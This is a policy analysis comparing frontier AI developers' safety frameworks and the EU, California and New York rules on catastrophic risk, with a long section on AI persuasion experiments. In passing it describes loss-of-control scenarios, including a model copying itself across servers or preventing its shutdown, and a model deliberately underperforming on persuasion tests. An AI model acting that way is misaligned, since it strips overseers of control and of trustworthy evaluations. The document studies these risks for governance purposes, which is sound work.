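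The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and covers four domains: CBRN weapons, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI writes that "early analysis" established that significant or severe outcomes are most likely in these domains. It explains in a footnote that the analysis followed the EU's Code of Practice, which names the same four risks, so xAI may have done little more than adopt the Code's list. xAI says it has developed scenarios that describe the causes, harms and mitigations of the most significant risks, but it does not publish them in the framework.

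The company explains why it assesses the domains separately. If a model becomes better at hacking, a cyberattack becomes more likely, but the risk of someone using the model to make a biological agent hardly changes.

xAI covers loss of control with evident reluctance. It calls the exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", which at Microsoft would be a reason to leave a capability out. It adds that many of them assume abilities it already tracks because of malicious use. A model that wanted to copy itself across servers or prevent its own shutdown, for example, would need hacking skills. One set of cyber tests can therefore provide evidence about both risks. The safeguards carry over less easily, because training a model to refuse criminal requests does little to stop it from doing something that nobody requested. xAI also measures tendencies that might make loss of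 control worse, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Of the four domains in xAI's framework, manipulation receives the least attention. The framework has a passage on how xAI addresses each of the other three, but none on manipulation. xAI does not list automated AI research and does not say why. The framework also refers to "risk tiers" without giving a figure for any of them, although xAI promised quantitative thresholds in both 2025 versions.

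### Lists that fit the company

The remaining five frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 vary more, partly because the companies make different products. Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, named cyberattacks, AI research, autonomous replication and "potentially" biological weapons. It promised to develop detailed tests for all four threats before deploying frontier coding models.

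G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has biological threats and offensive cybersecurity on its "initial list" of risks. It pays particular attention to biological design tools, AI systems that help design things such as proteins. G42 acknowledges that there is less research on how to evaluate these tools, but considers it critical to develop safeguards for them. Meta, by contrast, regards immature evaluation methods as a reason to keep a risk out of its main framework.

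The South Korean internet company Naver divides its risks into loss of control and misuse, much as xAI did in 2025, and gives biochemical weapons as an example of misuse. These categories are so broad that they could include almost any risk, and because Naver sets no capability thresholds, they commit the company to little in any particular case.

Cohere's and NVIDIA's safety frameworks focus the least on catastrophes. METR notes that both emphasise risks in particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophic ones. Cohere sells its models to businesses, and several of the risks its framework covers, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination, could affect a customer in ordinary use. Because the Seoul commitments do not define "severe", Cohere could publish a framework that includes these risks and still say it had kept its promise.

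NVIDIA's list of risks includes large-scale unlawful discrimination as well as cyber offence, CBRN weapons and manipulation. Its risk categories depend on a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy, so the same model could raise more concern when it operates machinery than when it answers questions. Microsoft, by contrast, moves risks that depend heavily on use out of its framework.

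### Twelve companies and six subjects

In the table below, "yes" means a company names the subject as a risk its framework covers, with or without a threshold. The last five rows show the frameworks as METR compared them in December 2025.

| Framework | Version | Biological and chemical | Nuclear and radiological | Cyber | AI research automation | Autonomy or loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
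| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | Yes | Research only | Yes | Yes | Research only | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | April 2026 | Yes | Emerging risk | Yes | Within loss of control | Yes | No |
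| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA | December 2025 comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | December 2025 comparison | No | No | Malware and insecure code | No | No | No |
| G42 | December 2025 comparison | Biological only | No | Yes | No | No | No |
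| Naver | December 2025 comparison | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Magic | December 2025 comparison | "Potentially" biological | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Anthropic's row covers only its Responsible Scaling Policy, not its separate compliance framework for California's law. OpenAI also has a second document for regulators.

Only Google DeepMind and Microsoft cover all six subjects in a single framework, while OpenAI covers them across its two frameworks. Nine of the twelve companies now name cyberattacks, one fewer than in METR's comparison, because Anthropic has since dropped its list of risks to investigate, which included them. Over the same period, the number of companies that list manipulation rose from two to five. Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI added it when they wrote or revised documents with new legal requirements in mind.

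### Kinds of justification

The companies' stated reasons fall into four groups, and some companies belong in more than one because they give different reasons for different parts of their lists.

| Main justification | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Explicit tests | Meta; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| Analysis of threats | Google DeepMind; Anthropic; Magic; Microsoft's first three domains; Amazon's automated research domain |
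| Shared industry or government work | xAI; OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework; Microsoft's two newer domains |
| None beyond a general description | Amazon's CBRN and cyber domains |

Microsoft's two conditions are close to explicit tests, but an outsider could not apply them with much confidence, because "short-to-medium term" has no date attached and Microsoft weighs severity and likelihood by judgement. It is harder to tell how Cohere, G42, Naver and NVIDIA chose their risks, because METR's summary lists the threats each company covers without giving the reasons.

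### Independent judgement or borrowing

Eleven of twelve companies list biological weapons. This agreement would be stronger evidence that the risk belongs in a safety framework if the companies had reached it independently, but their documents suggest that many of them took the idea at least partly from one another.

In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* reported that the published frameworks typically contained "slight variations on the same core" threshold. That core threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use biological threats, compared with other available resources. Companies that consulted the same biosecurity experts might have arrived at this threshold separately, but such close agreement would be surprising if none of them had read the others' work.

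The evidence for xAI is its wording, which resembles Google DeepMind's. xAI describes CBRN risks as those of "models assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution of" such a threat, a phrase Google DeepMind had used in September 2025. Both companies now write "threat" where Google DeepMind had written "attack" in the February 2025 version of its framework. In that earlier version, Google DeepMind also said it had chosen its misuse domains "based on early research", which is similar to xAI's "early analysis". xAI credits only the Code of Practice, and both companies may have drawn on some other text, but they are unlikely to have arrived at this phrasing independently.

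Developers can also start from a template. METR (2025) published an example framework built around the Code's four risks, which it calls the "four primary risk categories". xAI uses a similar phrase, "four primary risk domains". Amazon thanks METR for feedback on its framework, refers to the Frontier Model Forum's work when it defines its tests, and describes industry groups as places to "adopt recommendations from other leading companies".

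Industry bodies can make a consensus look broader than it is. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* found an emerging consensus that frameworks should include CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. Microsoft had published a list of the same three domains four months earlier, and its 2026 framework cites the report as an example of forum work that the company contributes to and learns from. If the forum summarises what companies have published, and the companies then cite the summary, those citations add little independent evidence of a consensus.

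Some of the companies' agreement reflects separate work, such as OpenAI's biological evaluations and Google DeepMind's study of past cyberattacks. The companies disagree about whom a model would have to help to cross a threshold. Amazon's cyber threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of the field, while one of Microsoft's critical thresholds concerns a low-skilled attacker.

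Borrowing can also be sensible. A small developer may have no biosecurity experts, and would do better to adopt a well-founded list than to invent a worse one. But if the original reasoning contained a mistake, the companies that borrowed it would repeat the mistake, and the agreement among their frameworks would make it harder to notice.

The companies agree less about cyberattacks, which is somewhat better evidence that they thought independently. Anthropic was unsure whether cyber operations required stricter safeguards, and Magic was similarly hesitant about biological weapons. Neither could have copied these doubts from the list of risks that most of the industry shares.

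## Risk lists set by law in Europe and the United States

Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI all had the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, in mind when they added harmful manipulation to their documents. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and they can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they are doing so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, interprets the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

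### The Code's four named risks

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Many harms could fit that description. In the safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that signatories must always assess:

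- CBRN: a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers.

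The drafters list the considerations behind this selection, including "international approaches", but don't argue for each of the four risks, so a reader can't tell why they included manipulation but not mass discrimination. The Code treats automated AI research as a possible source of the four risks, mainly of loss of control, so it doesn't list it as a fifth. This is probably why xAI and OpenAI have no separate domain for it in the documents they wrote with the Code in mind.

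For each of the four named risks, a signatory must write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Code allows other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but only for risks outside the four. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves a risk off its main list if OpenAI can't measure it, whereas the Code requires companies to find a way to measure the four risks it names.

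### How signatories look for other risks

Besides these four risks, signatories must list others to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The drafters' examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, loss of privacy, concentration of power and harm to animals. To make this list, companies draw on research, incidents involving their own and similar models, and information from the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the rules.

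A company then checks each candidate against three essential characteristics, which come from the Act's definition of systemic risk. It also considers six characteristics that count in favour of a risk but are not required:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the number of people the model reaches.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can mitigate it.
- It can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions.
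- Its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code includes both speed and irreversibility, but a risk with neither can still qualify. The hypothetical investment fraud with slow losses probably fails OpenAI's timing test, but it could count as systemic under the Code, since the losses grow with the model's reach and the Code lists economic security among its examples. It would not count if an older, weaker model could run the scam just as well, because the risk would then not be specific to the most advanced models.

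The Code also invokes the precautionary principle when the science is too poor for a complete assessment. Companies should then consider trends in adoption and research in identifying risks.

The open-ended search may add little. The Code does not specify how many of the six characteristics a risk must have to qualify, and a company can complete the process and conclude that no risk beyond the four named ones does. xAI's framework and OpenAI's regulatory document both contain exactly those four. However, signatories must describe their search to the AI Office in a report on each model, so officials may see candidate risks that the public does not.

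### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code in September 2026, and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only. The twelve companies whose safety frameworks METR compared divide as follows:

| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| The whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| The safety chapter only | xAI |
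| Neither | G42, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA |

Mistral AI and IBM also signed the whole Code. The safety chapter is relevant only to companies with models advanced enough to pose systemic risk, so the signatures of small developers are little evidence of how they treat catastrophic risks.

xAI announced its partial signature in July 2025, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. Meta declined to sign. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta is still subject to the Act, since under the European Commission's *General FAQ* a company that stays out of the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means. But it has made no commitment to assess these four risks in particular, and its framework still omits manipulation.

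A company can sign and still leave some of the four risks out of its best-known framework. Amazon signed, but its February 2025 framework does not cover manipulation or loss of control.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's legislature set figures for the harm and listed the ways in which a model could cause it. Under SB 53, in the copy published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to one of two results. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of these things:

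- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The second route seems to exclude even a very damaging attack if a human hacker directs it closely and uses the model as an assistant, because the model is then acting under human oversight. The Code's cyber risk includes both attacks like this and attacks a model carries out without oversight. California's list omits political manipulation. It includes fraud, as "theft by false pretense", but only if the model runs the scheme by itself and the losses count as one incident, a term the act does not define.

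The act also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). This resembles the "net new" tests of OpenAI and Meta, but it avoids the problem in Meta's 2025 wording because a rival's chatbot does not count as a public source. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not apply to a model that carries out an attack by itself.

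The figure of 50 was a late change. An earlier version of the bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The act does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so nobody has a standing duty to propose adding new ways that catastrophic harm could arise.

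SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the requirement covers about five to eight companies, including Meta.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act originally covered "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had agreed amendments with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains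 that the amendments replaced critical harm with California's definition of catastrophic risk.

The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, has the same figures, the same three routes and the same exclusions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main differences are in how fully developers must describe their practices and how soon they must report incidents:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
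|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from one incident | The same |
| What the framework must do | Describe how the developer "approaches" thresholds, safeguards and other subjects | Describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |

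New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to follow the developer's own framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the New York and California laws require identical frameworks. But New York's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the act, so practice in the two states could still diverge.

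### OpenAI's second list

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet both sets of rules. It is the framework that California's law requires. In Europe, it is the public summary of a fuller document that OpenAI must share with the AI Office under the Code.

OpenAI takes its descriptions of cyber offence and CBRN risk almost verbatim from the Code. For loss of control, it combines the Code's definition with California's list of crimes. It also uses California's figures, but it writes of more than 50 "fatalities", whereas the act also counts serious injuries. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the act's figure but not OpenAI's. This difference may have no practical effect, because OpenAI also states that the document covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

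| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers, within CBRN |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Within CBRN, but no tier refers to them |
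| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Treated as a source of loss of control |
| Autonomy and evading oversight | Research Categories | Three exploratory tiers, within loss of control |
| Manipulation | Not covered | Listed, without defined tiers |

OpenAI can keep both lists because it uses the Preparedness Framework to decide which capabilities most need advance preparation, and the other document to show regulators how it handles the risks they have named. OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the computing power thresholds that bring a model under the law. A model that falls under both documents has to satisfy both, but a risk that appears in only one is handled only under that document.

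In its regulatory document, OpenAI adopted the law's definition of severe harm but kept its own view of how capable a model must be before that harm becomes a concern. An attack that killed 200 people would count as severe under this document but not under the Preparedness Framework, which sets a higher figure. However, the document's second biological tier describes the same help to novices as the Framework's High threshold.

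OpenAI's framework fits the Code least well on manipulation. The Code calls for measurable risk tiers and estimates of likelihood and severity, and the framework does not yet provide these for manipulation. OpenAI may have supplied more in the documents it sends to the AI Office.

### What the companies still decide

The law now lists some risks that a company must cover, but the company's own criteria still largely determine how it handles each one.

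The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations and scrutiny in proportion to the risk. But the company makes the first estimate of that risk, so one that thinks manipulation is a minor danger can argue for less thorough testing of it. California and New York require developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but neither state's law sets a threshold or explicitly requires one for each route to catastrophe.

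The duty to pause depends even more on what companies write, because neither state law has a general rule against releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Both laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, which turns a voluntary promise to hold back a dangerous model into a legal duty. This also gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

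Whether a commitment is legally binding may also depend on which document contains it. OpenAI commits to halting development at the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, but the document it designates for California is its Frontier Governance Framework. That document commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but does not repeat the commitment to halt development. The stricter commitment therefore seems to fall outside the framework that California requires OpenAI to follow. However, California also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and that rule applies beyond the designated framework.

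Under the Code, signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must restrict, withhold or recall it as necessary. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that the Code leaves companies discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such value judgements, and that companies explain their decision at each one.

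Her objection is strong for thresholds and acceptable risk, but weaker for the choice of the four risks, because the Code does not leave that choice to companies. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to go beyond what companies disclose by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures. If the AI Office is willing to reject a company's criteria, these powers could take control of what "acceptable" means away from companies.

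A legal minimum may also make it easier for companies to keep their own lists short. Anthropic signed the whole Code, but if only the law requires it to cover a risk, it plans to handle that risk outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. It removed nuclear weapons from the policy's thresholds eight weeks after California's law took effect. Anthropic has not connected the two events, but by then it had a separate legal duty to manage that risk.

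## Persuasion and manipulation

Several companies added harmful manipulation to their lists of covered risks because of the EU's Code of Practice. Developers that chose their own risks disagree more sharply about this domain than about any other. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its framework from December 2023 until April 2025, when it removed the category. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later.

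Persuasion overlaps with manipulation, but it includes any successful attempt to change someone's mind, even with true facts and good arguments. OpenAI's document for regulators describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", for example through election interference or covert influence campaigns. Most experiments measure persuasion because it is easier to record whether people changed their minds than to judge whether the means were fair.

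### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

Under OpenAI's first framework, a model was Critical for persuasion if its content could get almost anyone "to take action on a belief that goes against their natural interest". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this threshold in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and describes the High level as roughly the skill of a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI had promised not to release a model at either level.

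In version 2, OpenAI gives three reasons for dropping the persuasion category, including that the framework covers only risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The first phrase suggests that persuasion fails the severity test, but the second could refer to any of the five tests, and OpenAI does not say which one persuasion fails.

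OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Its examples concern provenance, records of where content came from. OpenAI sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that works on such records, and has supported state legislation on provenance in Florida and California.

OpenAI says it instead addresses persuasion through its usage policies, its investigations of misuse and its Model Spec, which prohibits using its products to manipulate political views.

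The last two reasons concern who should respond to the risk, and do not show that persuasion fails a test. By contrast, OpenAI tracks biology even though its planned response to a model at the Critical level in that category includes a society-wide measure, contributing to pandemic preparedness.

OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category either, although a capability can qualify for that list without passing the five tests. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to that list in the same revision but does not explain why it did not move persuasion. Some Research Categories still cover parts of the subject. The long-range autonomy category includes "successful social engineering attacks", in which a model tricks people into helping it, and the undermining safeguards category includes deception.

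OpenAI covers manipulation again in its regulatory document of May 2026, but less fully than the other three risks. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for those three and is still working out how to assess manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and adds that "this risk tier" may change substantially, although the document does not contain a tier for manipulation. The wording of this caveat closely follows a note that Google DeepMind attached to its own manipulation threshold.

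### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind defines the domain as the risk that someone misuses a highly manipulative model in ways that could reasonably result in large-scale harm. A model reaches the Critical Capability Level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" by interacting with people in certain high-stakes contexts. The change must also be likely to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

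This is a demanding threshold. A model might not reach it if it changed people's opinions but not their actions, or if it succeeded only occasionally. Outsiders can't apply the threshold precisely, because the framework doesn't specify which contexts are high-stakes or how large a change must be to count as substantial.

The company calls this level exploratory, a term OpenAI also uses, but a model that reached the level would still need a safety case before external release. OpenAI's regulatory document has no level of manipulation that would trigger a similar requirement.

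Google DeepMind tests models on scenarios from its threat modelling, as it does in its other domains. It has also studied manipulation with human participants. According to Intelligibberish's *A Chatbot Changed People's Morals in One Conversation* (2026), a study of 10,000 people in March 2026 showed that AI can manipulate beliefs and behaviour when someone deliberately prompts it to. This kind of test suits a domain about misuse because it measures what a malicious user could achieve. It would not measure how often a model manipulates people without instructions, but the domain does not cover that.

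### The other developers

| Developer | Treatment of persuasion or manipulation | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not listed | Version 2 of its policy: too poorly understood to include in its commitments |
| Meta | Not listed | None specific; other processes handle gradual or partly remediable harms |
| Amazon | Not listed | None |
| Microsoft | Listed since February 2026, without thresholds | Part of an update that followed the EU Code and new state laws |
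| xAI | Listed in June 2026, with no account of its safeguards | Analysis that followed the EU Code |
| NVIDIA | Listed in METR's December 2025 comparison | Not in the comparison |
| Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver | Not listed in the same comparison | Not in the comparison |

Anthropic's reason fitted the conditional promises in its policy at the time, but that reason is weaker now that researchers have studied the capability in large experiments. In one of them, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models from four developers and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

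### Is the risk plausible?

For persuasion to cause severe harm, a model must change what many people think or do, and that change must then lead to mass death or enormous losses.

Strong evidence now supports the first part. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

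| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

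The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, participants gave an average of 21.3 pence more after talking to the model and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

No experiment has tested the second part of the pathway, but a hostile group could, for example, use chatbots to turn people against a vaccine during an epidemic, and thousands might die. A scenario like this is enough to pass OpenAI's plausibility test, which sets no minimum probability.

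### Can anyone measure it?

Researchers can measure persuasion directly with randomised experiments. Chen and colleagues found differences between models, which suggests that a company could set a threshold. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation may also serve as an easily measured early indicator. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that this number accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

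However, OpenAI requires tests that "closely track" the potential for severe harm, and a short conversation in a paid study may not reliably predict the effects of a real campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their participants chose to take part, and that people who would avoid such conversations may respond differently. They also cite earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on behaviour, so a test of opinions may not predict what people will do.

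This gap is a real difficulty, but OpenAI accepts a similar one in biology, where it uses a model's answers to questions about laboratory work to infer how far a novice could get in making a weapon. If OpenAI excluded persuasion because of this gap, it would be applying the measurability test more strictly to persuasion than to biology.

### Would the harm be severe?

The results so far give some support to OpenAI's view that persuasion is not a severe enough risk. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants rated the policies again. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared by a follow-up about four and a half months later.

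Reach is another limit, because few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes debating policy with a stranger's chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it, and a campaign needs voters to do both. If 5% of an electorate had a conversation as persuasive as those in the experiments, average agreement across the whole electorate would be about 0.65 points higher at first and less than 0.1 points higher ten months later. The initial shift might decide a very close vote if the conversations took place just before it, though a point on an agreement scale is not the same as a percentage point of the vote.

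OpenAI measures severity in deaths, injuries and economic damage, so a stolen election would not count as severe by itself. The EU's Code, however, lists the manipulation of large populations as a risk in its own right. This is a difference in values that better experiments would not settle.

The severity test is also easier to pass than these results suggest. A capability area needs just one plausible threat model that ends in severe harm, and the vaccine campaign is arguably one. Current models don't have to be able to cause the harm, either. OpenAI tracked biology long before it thought its models could give novices meaningful help.

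### Is it net new?

Persuasion fails the net new test if OpenAI describes the outcome only as "propaganda", but it probably passes if the description includes scale and cost. In 2021, a campaign that wanted a tailored conversation with every voter needed a person to hold each one.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found evidence that AI's advantage comes mainly from how much text it can produce. The model wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the model to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The ability to produce so much text also makes it cheap to persuade people on a large scale.

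### Is it instantaneous or irremediable?

Opinions usually change slowly, so persuasion can pass the timing test only if its harms are irremediable. The decline in the effects over several months suggests that many of them fade without intervention. However, Intelligibberish describes another experiment in which shifts in people's moral views had grown two weeks after a conversation with a chatbot.

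Research on society's defences gives partial support to OpenAI's case for society-wide measures:

- Labels that identify a message as AI-generated seem to do little. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages were just as persuasive with them.
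- Disclosing the purpose of a chatbot works better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the conversation that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues, by an estimated two points or more on each.
- A general warning can also help, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), whose participants read it before a model tried to change their views.

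OpenAI's examples of society-wide measures concern provenance and resemble the labels that had no effect. The card was more effective, but whoever runs the chatbot has to display it, and people running a covert campaign would not.

Some consequences also last longer than the opinions that caused them. A voter may return to her old views within a year while the government she helped elect is still in office, and someone persuaded to refuse a vaccine may die of the disease it would have prevented. Whether such harms count as irremediable depends on whether "remediate" means repairing the damage or stopping it in time.

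This timing test probably explains much of the disagreement between the two companies. Google DeepMind also expects manipulation to cause harm slowly, but it has no such test to keep the risk off its list.

### Objections to the removal

Mowshowitz thinks the timing test is the only technical explanation for the removal. He accepts that a harm people can deal with after it starts may not belong in the framework. But he argues that persuasion could be impossible to stop once it began, because the people who might stop it "would be persuaded not to".

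The best reply is that this would take a far more persuasive model than any in the experiments. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, so about half did not. Opponents, courts and journalists who remained unpersuaded could still respond. This reply works for today's models, but Mowshowitz is worried about future ones and argues that a company should track a risk long before it becomes a problem. OpenAI no longer requires a persuasion test before release, so it might learn of a sharp rise in persuasive ability from outside researchers, after the model was in use.

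He also warns that a model at the old Critical level could convince people that it was not. A randomised experiment provides some protection because it compares the ratings of many strangers and does not depend on the testers' impressions, but it would not help if the model deliberately performed badly.

Mowshowitz's objections are strongest against the removal of the Critical threshold. A model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests might cause severe harm before society could respond. OpenAI could have kept that threshold and left ordinary political persuasion to its usage policies.

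Goldman and Kahn (2025), in the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, who objected that the decision "ignores context" because persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states. OpenAI could reply that the framework is for harms to thousands of people and that other policies protect individuals. That reply addresses harm to a single child better than harm in authoritarian states, where a government could use the technology on a whole population.

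Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power" of language models. The 2026 experiments support his claim that models are becoming more persuasive, but that doesn't by itself show that the harm would be severe. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models approach it. In OpenAI's defence, it had no explicit criteria before 2025, and any company that applies criteria for the first time may find that an old entry does not meet them. OpenAI could have answered Bogen more convincingly by publishing how it judged persuasion against each criterion.

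Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral. He thought OpenAI might now leave persuasion to society and regulators or to its own usage rules, and noted that the political effects of AI persuasion were still contested. An AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous defended the decision, calling terms of service a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion. He said such persuasion was harder to test before release and less clearly defined than weapons or cyberattacks.

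However, OpenAI's terms of service and monitoring restrict only its customers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive models could themselves gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for, and OpenAI's misuse investigations are not designed to detect OpenAI doing this. Google DeepMind's manipulation domain has a similar limit, since it covers threat actors who misuse a model and not the company's own choices about what the model promotes.

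## Cyberattacks

Developers agree more about cyberattacks than about manipulation, and most of their safety frameworks name cyberattacks as a risk. But companies that name the risk don't always make the same commitments. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, February 2026) has a table of the forum's member companies' cyber thresholds, including one for Anthropic. The wording of Anthropic's threshold came from its list of capabilities to investigate, for which the company had said the threshold was "not clear at present". Anthropic dropped the list eleven days after the forum published the table.

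### Threshold, investigation or no entry

| Developer | Status of cyberattacks | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tracked Category with two thresholds | Automation could tip the balance towards attackers; a skilled model might also bypass OpenAI's own safeguards |
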